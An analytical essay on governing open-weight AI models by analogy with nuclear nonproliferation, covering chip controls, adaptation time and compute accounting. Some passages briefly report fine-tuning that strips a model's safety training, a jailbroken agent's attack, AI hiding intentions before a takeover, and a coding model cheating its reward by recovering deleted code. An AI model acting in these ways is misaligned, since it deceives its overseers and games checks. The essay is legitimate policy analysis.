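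Özcan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that openness should depend on a risk assessment. Developers could publish a model if credible evidence showed that they had dealt with its risks, and would otherwise withhold it or restrict access. No common standard existed at the time, so one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. The European Union's voluntary code of practice already encouraged developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, because monitoring use afterwards is difficult.

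Such a system would need nearly every country with a capable developer to take part. A test required only in the United States would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. In the Anthropic post, Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. That shared interest is a reason for the two governments to agree on tests for biological risks, but a weaker reason for China to hold back a model that is useful to its companies and dangerous mainly to other countries' computer networks.

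Governments would at least get some warning. In October 2026, closed models held the top eight places on a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and open models were a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor*. If closed models stay ahead, a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a closed model, whose developer can still screen questions and shut down accounts. Testers could study the ability there, but governments would have only a few months to agree on a response before someone could publish an open model with the same ability.

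## The view that AI has no equivalent of fissile material

Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations reject the premise behind controls on both chips and weights, that AI depends on something governments can withhold. They made their case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), when the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI were both citing the IAEA as a model for governing AI.

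Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. Its members let some countries have nuclear material for power stations and refuse it to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only while outsiders can't get the goods anywhere else, and Kahn and Horowitz argue that no input to AI meets this condition.

### Scarcity, generality and strategic value

Chips come closest to being AI's equivalent of fissile material. Kahn and Horowitz accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate the supply chain, but expect this to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to catch up and know-how slightly below the frontier is already spreading. They add that smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and they point to the gains from better algorithms. Model weights are an even worse candidate, since anyone can copy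 software and companies often profit from making their models widely available.

Good open models might also reduce demand for controlled chips. Kahn and Horowitz argue that states will have much less reason to build large stockpiles of advanced chips if models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, most crime and core military work such as intelligence and logistics. The argument is stronger for a logistics office than for a government that wants the best model in the world, though even the logistics office needs some chips to run its model.

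A cartel controlling model weights would need to include China. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, users would probably turn to Chinese models.

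Kahn and Horowitz also argue that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. The most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every sector and is not itself a weapon. They take seriously the worry that a model could help an unskilled person make a weapon of mass destruction, but in 2025 they were unsure whether the danger was real. They point out that more physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier for a country to acquire, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

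The comparison with degrees is weak. A university takes years to train each physicist, while one published model could advise thousands of people at once. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were unusually able and still took three years. AI's generality makes controls burdensome but not impossible.

Their remaining argument is that AI and nuclear weapons differ in strategic value. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so the important difference is between having the bomb and not having it. Kahn and Horowitz cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much that difference matters. They compare AI to aircraft carriers and combustion engines, whose value depends on how well they perform. Kahn and Horowitz allow one possible exception, a superintelligence that gave its creator a lasting lead, but call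 the concept ambiguous and unproven.

If this view is right, it is hard to say where a limit on chips should go. The IAEA can define a significant quantity because a state with far too little plutonium has no bomb. A developer with half the chips can train for twice as long or settle for a somewhat worse model. Some individual abilities may still appear abruptly. For example, a model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be harmless, while a slightly better one completes the attack. Testers could look for such thresholds in the models, but couldn't infer them from the number of chips.

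### The missing line between civil and military use

In *AI and the A-bomb*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) note that bombs and advanced models both need finite physical inputs that few actors have enough of. This similarity favours chip controls. But Klyman and Piliero think nuclear controls also rely on a clear line between peaceful and military programmes, and that AI has no such line.

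A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing the spent fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to hold them to peaceful uses. The harmful uses of an AI system can't be separated from the beneficial ones in this way. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's marketing emails could also write disinformation.

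Klyman and Piliero distinguish too sharply between peaceful and military nuclear technology. France reprocesses spent fuel to make more reactor fuel, although they say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also go on to enrich it for a bomb. The line between the two uses is partly an agreement about where to stop, and it works because inspectors can measure how far a country has gone, which they can't do with an AI model.

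They also stress how many developers there are. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A government that helps another with a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies can often see. Klyman and Piliero take a narrower position than Kahn and Horowitz. They accept that governments could use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models, but consider containing the models once they are built next to impossible, because they are software.

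Specialists in nuclear policy have since reached a similar view of released weights. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes an essay by Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche, who write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that others can use and improve. Sastry and colleagues had said much the same while arguing for chip controls, so people who disagree about chips can agree that releasing weights has no nuclear precedent.

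### Where restricted users might go

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues, from the perspective of countries with few chips, that even a restriction that works in theory could leave regulators worse informed. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the processors used for AI. The United States alone has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. For many other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to run capable AI without sending their data to a foreign company.

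If governments restrict those models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects some users to get AI through informal channels. Others would depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Auditors would lose sight of activity they can now partly see. A monitored cloud service with subsidised access would keep more users in view, though not those who are deliberately hiding.

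Restrictions could plausibly push people towards hidden copies of open models, but the evidence for this is thin. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows people ignoring company bans, but not moving to hidden copies of open models. Many public tools run on the provider's own servers, where the provider can still see what users do. Gomes also notes that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, but developers published those under rules that mostly allowed it. Neither figure is evidence of what would happen if governments restricted only the most dangerous models. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

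There is better evidence that keeping weights private doesn't fully protect a model's safeguards. Gomes cites work by Qi and colleagues, who undermined the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, using as few as ten examples and less than $0.20. The company can at least watch for such misuse and close the account.

Gomes thinks weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges, and recalls that the attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code. But Gomes concludes that governments should control the hardware. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority, and an international body with functions like the IAEA's would oversee the system. Chips already in use would remain outside it for years.

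One of the proposed rules is hard to reconcile with the defence of openness. It would allow the most capable models to run only on registered hardware, in a way that prevented unauthorised copies. A model that nobody can copy without permission is not open-weight in the usual sense, so on the models that cause the most concern, Gomes's position is close to that of the people who would restrict them.

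### The industry's case for open weights

The letter defending open weights that Anthropic did not sign appeared on 24 July 2026. According to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026), it had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, which Microsoft hosts on its website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

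The signatories say little about weapons. Their first reason is that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. These organisations can use cheap, specialised models for everyday tasks and save the most expensive ones for problems that need them. Open weights also create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers, as well as among model developers. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

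They also argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers already use, so that they can find and repair security weaknesses. They add that closed models can suffer break-ins or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. As the previous section described, Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders.

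The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition and ask for rigorous testing and for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Testing fits their admission, but waiting for demonstrated harm does not, because if nobody can recall a published model, evidence that arrives after publication can only help with later models.

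The companies' commercial interests don't show whether this view is right. When the letter launched, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that as leaders in closed models they would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google had signed by 3 August. Many other signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which customers run open models. The letter is good evidence of the harm a general ban would do, but it isn't evidence that governments couldn't stop a particular model before its release.

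### Rules for conduct

Kahn and Horowitz would build on institutions that manage technologies many people already have. They name the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies. They also suggest the US Food and Drug Administration and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Regulators already cover most places where AI might be used, from bank loans to weapons testing, and could add standards for AI.

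Such bodies work well with organisations that want permission to operate. An airline needs landing rights and passengers, so it has reason to meet the standard, but a criminal running a downloaded model on rented chips doesn't need a certificate. The Food and Drug Administration differs from the other precedents because it can keep an unapproved drug off the market. The same power over AI would look much like the pre-release tests that Amodei wants.

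Klyman and Piliero want governments to limit what states do with AI. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither country could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted how their navies behaved but did not limit the ships themselves, which helped it last as the technology changed. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give a government a reason to stop a reckless release at home, so the treaty is the most useful of these precedents for open weights.

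Others who know the nuclear field prefer to start with small steps. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants thought models based on the IAEA might not suit AI, partly because private companies lead AI development and AI's risks are less certain than those of nuclear war. The policy options drawn up afterwards favour building norms and confidence gradually.

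### How much exclusion a control needs

Kahn and Horowitz are right that chip controls can't "completely lock down technology diffusion", but nuclear controls don't meet that standard either. Pakistan and North Korea both learned to enrich uranium. Nuclear controls are still valuable because they make building a bomb slow, expensive and conspicuous for nearly everyone else. Gomes similarly compares hardware controls to door locks, which are worth having even though burglars sometimes get in. Smuggling is also evidence that the chips are scarce, since a buyer who could order them freely wouldn't need a smuggler.

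The claim that AI's value is continuous also supports the case for imperfect controls. A few dozen kilograms of leaked highly enriched uranium may give the recipient a bomb, but a state that wanted a hundred thousand chips and gets a few hundred is still far short, and its models will be worse or arrive later. Imperfect controls can therefore have some benefit against a rival whose plans depend on scale. They do much less against terrorists, who don't need scale, so Kahn and Horowitz's argument is stronger in that case.

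Hatz answers the critics differently, by looking at what researchers use the nuclear comparison for. In the 43 works reviewed, it often serves as a warning, which can be useful because the two technologies differ. Researchers who examined an "IAEA for AI" found that the IAEA has trouble enforcing its rules and that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Some concluded that inspectors should monitor chips rather than what models can do. Another work cites the Soviet spies who penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and warns AI developers not to count on secrecy to give them time for safety research.

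The number of works is weak evidence of how many researchers accept the comparison. Hatz searched for works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and excluded those that don't engage closely with a nuclear case or make no recommendation for AI. These criteria would have excluded many outright sceptics. But the argument about warnings doesn't depend on the count, and at least one prominent sceptic also draws lessons from nuclear history. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon, calls the analogy troubled but still recommends the history of nuclear verification to people designing checks on AI. They note that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements were political, though technology also set limits, and expect the same of AI.

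## The view that chip controls only buy time

Some writers accept that chip controls can't stop a capability from spreading, but support them for the delay. In their view, the controls affect who gets a capability first and when it reaches a particular person or state. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, expected restrictions on compute to "slow, but not halt" the spread. How much the delay is worth depends on how long it lasts and what people do with it.

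### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out the reasoning for this view in a simple model. Heim also worked with Sastry on the main case for chip controls, so the view comes partly from supporters of the controls.

Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training. The hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the algorithms determine how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

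*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips and algorithms both improve over time, so any given level of performance gets cheaper to reach. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost about $5.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Both happen at once, and the performance effect benefits the richest developers as much as anyone.

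In a simple example, a leader has 16 units of compute and a follower has 1. Better methods quadruple the effectiveness of each unit every year. Ability X requires 16 units at the starting efficiency. The table shows each developer's effective compute, measured in starting units.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 1 |
| After one year | 64 | 4 |
| After two years | 256 | 16 |

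The leader can train a model with X immediately, and the follower can after two years. By then the leader's compute is worth 256 units, so the follower has matched the leader's old model but is still behind the new one by a factor of 16.

Chip controls have to become much tighter to buy a little more time. The delay in years is the logarithm of the compute gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain, here log 16 / log 4 = 2. If a government cut the follower's compute to a quarter, the gap would grow to 64-fold and the delay to three years. Another cut to a quarter would add one more year. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, each such cut would add about nine months.

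Leaders usually buy more chips every year, which changes the delay for newer abilities. If the leader in the example doubled its compute annually, it would have the equivalent of 1,024 units after two years, and the follower would need three more years to reach that level. The follower would still reach X on the same date. Scharre projected a similar pattern for developers cut off from better chips. If US export controls worked perfectly, those developers would pay about ten times as much for training by 2027 and could not keep up with the frontier, but they would still reproduce earlier frontier models two to three years late, provided that new methods kept spreading.

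That proviso matters because, in the basic model, everyone gets better methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023, so competitors had to rediscover them, learn of them through leaks or hire people who knew them. This secrecy lengthens the delay even without chip controls.

A leader's advantage also shrinks when better performance stops being useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a far larger program would hardly improve on that. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. If a model can reliably guide someone through making a known virus, a better model adds little to that attack, and a follower who reaches the same level is just as dangerous.

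Some dangerous abilities could also appear first in smaller models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, but a specialised biological model could be an exception, and monitoring the biggest data centres would miss it.

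### What publication does to the delay

The example so far assumes that the follower has to train its own model. If someone publishes the weights of a model with X, the follower no longer has to. If the leader publishes its weights after six months, the follower has X then instead of after two years. A student with a thousandth of the follower's compute could also have X at that point, if the student can find hardware to run the model.

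A company other than the leader could also publish a model with X. If a third company with 4 units of compute trained one after a year and published it, everyone would have X a year earlier than the follower could have trained it. Restricting the follower's chips would have achieved nothing, but restricting the third company's chips would have postponed the release for everybody. Amodei makes a version of this argument in the post for Anthropic, where he expects chip controls on China to help indirectly against misuse because they hamper the training of models that US law can't reach.

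### What the time is for

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks many proposals for nonproliferation confuse two aims. One is to limit who can build the most advanced models of the day, which keep requiring more compute. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, away from everyone. The second aim gets harder each year because the ability gets cheaper to develop. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner asks what would happen if engineers kept finding ways to make a small nuclear weapon from less uranium, at lower enrichment. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

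Toner was replying to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She would instead use the time before such models spread to prepare for them. She calls the period between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use the best models to find and repair software flaws, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against biological attacks, governments can stockpile protective equipment and require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders.

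This kind of preparation also avoids some of the drawbacks of restriction. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) notes that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but would also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. If society can tolerate the knowledge being available, those people can keep using it.

In Toner's view, developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping the weights of their newest models private for a while, and testers can lengthen it by identifying dangerous abilities sooner. Britain had an example of early warning in December 2026. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network without help. Britain's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

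Such a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Pilz and colleagues doubt that AI companies will build enough defences unprompted, and suggest that governments may have to pay for them. A defensive system might also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates risks. Toner worries that the buffer could also end early if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

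In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues for using the time differently. It wants tighter compute controls so that democracies can secure a commanding lead over China by then. Toner thinks chip controls are much more realistic for limiting who reaches the frontier than for stopping terrorists. But a lead protects a hospital from attacks using a downloaded model only if someone uses that lead to build the hospital's defences.

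### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that people worried about AI should not yet campaign against open weights, although he doubts open weights can last. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If companies learn to control their closed models while an open one remains dangerous, they will have that long to warn everyone and prepare.

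Alexander's argument about criminals and terrorists is political. He thinks the public hates taking precautions against a disaster and then overreacts after one, and he cites the September 11 attacks and Covid. He therefore expects anyone who demands precautions early to use up a lot of political goodwill and probably lose. He would demand them early only where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

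Alexander expects that criminals using open models to hack would do billions of dollars of damage, people would sue the companies that had let them in, and the government would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He expects a small biological attack to lead to a ban too. But he thinks a superintelligent AI that meant to take over might cause no smaller disaster first, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He also thinks open weights deserve a chance, since people who own their models depend less on a few companies, and defenders may cope better than he expects.

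The six months help only if the developer of the closed model notices the dangerous ability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. Alexander's argument then depends on an attack that is small, comes early and is clearly caused by an open model. The government must then be able to stop the next release, even if the developer is in another country, and the models already public must not be capable of much worse attacks.

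The events of autumn 2026 were a partial test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described an onslaught of critical software vulnerabilities, nicknamed "Black October", as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. More people and money went into repairs, and incident responders were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. This response was closer to Toner's adaptation than to the ban Alexander predicts. But it is an ambiguous guide to how larger shocks would unfold, because people can fix software flaws once they are disclosed.

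It may be hard to tell whether open weights are to blame for an attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reported on an agent built with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Attackers can also jailbreak closed models, getting them to comply with requests they would normally refuse, so a ban on open weights might not have prevented the attack. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, described a much larger theft of passwords, keys and other credentials. Investigators would have to establish which model the thieves used before a government could treat that theft as a reason to restrict open models.

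### Slow defences and a large first disaster

Six months is too short for some defences. Toner warns that power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure may find it extremely difficult to overhaul their security, and Amodei expects biological defence to take years. If a defence takes three years to build and an open model arrives after six months, people are exposed for two and a half years even if work starts on the first day, and for at least three if it starts only after an attack. Scharre warned in 2024 that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

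The first disaster may also be enormous. In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt (2025) guesses that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those deaths would come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid, which he says killed about 30 million. One such pandemic every 300 years would produce that average. In nearly every year nobody would die, so a pandemic might be the first clear evidence of the danger.

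Alexander accepts that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the period when AI makes attackers only slightly more effective. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments. Greenblatt's essay gives some support to the first reply by suggesting that a widely publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States. A small first disaster might then lead to more attacks even as it prompted governments to act. The second reply depends on how governments respond to a wave of hacking, because banning open weights would also reduce the biological danger, but funding software repairs would not.

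Greenblatt acknowledges that his figure is very uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. His practical advice is nearly the same as Alexander's. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and thinks open models reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. He therefore wouldn't campaign against releasing models at this level, though he would probably consider release harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research. Alexander can recommend waiting because he expects the early harm to be small. Greenblatt expects it to be large, so his advice makes sense only if the benefit to safety research is even larger, which he admits is uncertain.

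They can agree on some preparations without settling that. Greenblatt thinks much stricter screening of DNA orders, including customer checks, could remove most of the danger from amateurs at this level. Screening would no longer be enough once models could substantially help with advanced bioweapons research. Governments could require it now, without waiting for an attack or deciding whether to restrict open weights.

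## How much of the work is already done in a released model

People who compare released weights to enriched uranium mean that the hard part is over by the time someone downloads the file. For uranium, engineers can calculate how much of the work is already done. A rough version of that calculation is possible for an AI model, but the answer depends heavily on what the downloader wants the model to do.

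### Separative work

An enrichment plant sorts uranium into a small portion that is rich in uranium-235, the product, and a large portion that has little of it, the tails. Separative work measures how much sorting the plant has done. It depends only on the quantities and concentrations, and not on the machines, as Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. In practice, as Goldston (2026) puts it in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, it is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and the separating power of each. Holdren spares readers the formula, but it is short:

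work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

*P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and *p*, *t* and *f* are the fractions of each that are uranium-235. *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either one. The result is in separative work units.

A plant that starts with natural uranium at 0.7 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails needs 224 kilograms of natural uranium and about 195 units of work to make one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium. The table shows how much of that work the plant has already done at each enrichment level.

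| Uranium-235 | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 224 kg | 0% |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 24 kg | 67% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 91% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also puts 20 per cent enrichment at about nine-tenths of the effort. Holdren calculates that reaching 5 per cent enrichment takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent, and that reaching 60 per cent takes 97 per cent of it. Goldston's figure for 60 per cent enrichment is 99 per cent. Iran's stock of 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent had taken about 55,330 units of work and needed only 564 more to reach 90 per cent. The formula reproduces the 564 if the last step discards uranium that is still 20 per cent uranium-235, which saves work but wastes some of that isotope.

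The early stages take the most work because the plant has to process much more material. Going from 0.7 to 4 per cent makes uranium-235 about six times more plentiful relative to uranium-238, and so does going from 60 to 90 per cent, so the gas must pass through roughly as many centrifuges in a row for each step. But the first step starts with 224 kilograms and the last with one and a half. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* reports that a tonne of natural uranium yields 120–130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapon material if enriched further.

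A country with a store of reactor fuel has done two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb, but it still needs an enrichment plant for the last third. Goldston calculates that a single group of 175 Iranian centrifuges, starting with uranium enriched to 60 per cent, could produce enough for one weapon every 25 days.

### The same sum for a model

As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per weight per token, and generating text takes 2. The 2 operations are one multiplication and one addition. Training also has to work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about 4 more. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same two figures.

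For many of the largest models, the calculation counts only the weights used for each token, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for its own model's training. These models contain separate blocks of weights called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it activates only 16 of its 896 experts, and 104 billion weights in all, for any one token.

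Suppose that a model with 104 billion active weights took 10²⁵ operations to train. (Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, need not have spent that amount; it is the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, according to Gomes.) At 6 operations per weight, the training run covered about 16 trillion tokens. At 2 operations per weight, the same computation would generate

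10²⁵ / (2 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 48 trillion tokens.

Someone who downloads this model and has chips with enough memory to run it can generate a billion tokens, enough for several thousand books, with about 0.002 per cent of the computation used to produce it. More than 99.99 per cent of the work was done before they started. By this measure, the model is closer to completion than Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

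This measure makes the comparison look closer than it is, though. Two one-kilogram batches of uranium enriched to the same level, with the same tails, represent the same amount of separative work, however inefficiently the plant ran. Training compute measures only how much computation a developer used. A developer who wasted half of it has not produced a more "enriched" model, and a later developer may get the same result with much less. The figure of 99.99 per cent also assumes that the model can already do what the downloader wants. If it can't, the relevant figure is the compute needed for further training.

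### Where developers spend the compute

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Many developers then add a shorter mid-training stage on more carefully chosen material. Post-training comes next and includes both fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

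In several recent models, the first stage, pre-training, still takes up most of the work. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours of pre-training (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and about 4,000 of post-training. Post-training's share is even smaller when counted in operations, about 0.6 per cent, because chips sit partly idle while a model writes out its attempts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, puts about 8.2 trillion of 8.5 trillion training tokens in pre-training. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team from a university in Abu Dhabi, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, 1.9 trillion in mid-training and 330 billion in fine-tuning. Its reinforcement learning took less than five days.

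Adapting somebody else's model can cost much less than making one. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pre-training for Indian languages, 17,205 of fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, these roughly 53,000 hours would cost between $80,000 and $160,000, though the actual cost was higher because the figures leave out failed runs and experiments. A narrower change may take very little compute. *Thomson* (2026) reports 87,842 GPU-hours for its large model and 210 for a separate model trained to re-align its values.

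Reinforcement learning is taking up a larger share of training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, notes in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and argues that pre-training compute has since become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to more reinforcement learning. Each token of a model's attempt at a task takes about 8 operations per active weight, 2 to write it and 6 to learn from it, not counting the work of scoring the result.

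Composer, a line of coding models from the software company Cursor, is the clearest case of later training using more compute than the released model it started from. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. It trained the model further on code, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated its customers' work, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's own share of the compute rose to 85 per cent, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

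So Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as the developers of its base model had used, and nearly six times as much on Composer 2.5. If the end product is Composer 2.5, the released model accounted for only 15 per cent of the total compute, whereas reactor fuel has already had a much larger share of the work needed to make weapon material. Some caution is warranted, because Cursor confirmed the origin of Composer 2 only after users had spotted references to Kimi, and it then had an obvious reason to stress its own contribution. The shares also measure compute, so they don't show that 85 per cent of the model's ability came from Cursor.

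Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Some think it mainly makes the model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. If so, a downloader could get much of the benefit without any training, by letting the original model try many times and keeping the best attempt. Cursor tested this by measuring both the average score and the best result from several attempts. If training only improved the choice among existing answers, the average should rise while the best result stayed flat. Both rose, so at least in this case, reinforcement learning seems to have let the model find solutions that the earlier model would rarely have found in the same number of tries.

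The growth of reinforcement learning has therefore shifted some of the work to after the base model is trained, though much more for Cursor than for EngGPT2, where the shift is very small. A released model can still include this later work. The K2 Team published its models both before and after reinforcement learning, so a downloader gets the benefit of both stages. Cursor sells Composer as a service, so someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 gets none of Cursor's additional training. A government estimating how much work a release saves would need to know which version the developer published.

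Some of the compute also shifts from training to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning unlocks harder tasks largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Generating those outputs takes compute every time. For a single user, the amount is still tiny compared with training. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to get about 27 per cent of the problems right in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. Generating the same number of tokens with the model in the worked example would take about a millionth of its training compute. The compute needed for long outputs matters more to someone who wants to run thousands of copies day and night.

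### Reactor fuel and finished material

A released model resembles weapons-grade material when it can already do something dangerous and only its training to refuse prevents it. People can train away the refusals with so little computing power that, as Gomes points out, the change falls below the threshold at which EU rules would give them a model provider's obligations. If a downloaded model could already plan and carry out an attack on a company's network, its refusals would be a poor reason to class it with reactor fuel.

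A model is more like reactor fuel if it lacks the ability but has a good enough general grounding in code or chemistry to be worth training further. That training may cost anything from thousands of dollars to several times as much as the original run. Composer is near the expensive end because Cursor wanted a coding model that could compete with the best. An attacker might need much less improvement.

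The extra training also takes more than compute. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to tell whether the model has succeeded. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor reports using 25 times as many artificial tasks as it did for Composer 2. Cursor also had to catch the model cheating. In one case, Composer recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file instead of working out how to write it. A group with plenty of chips could still train a model badly if it lacked people who noticed such problems.

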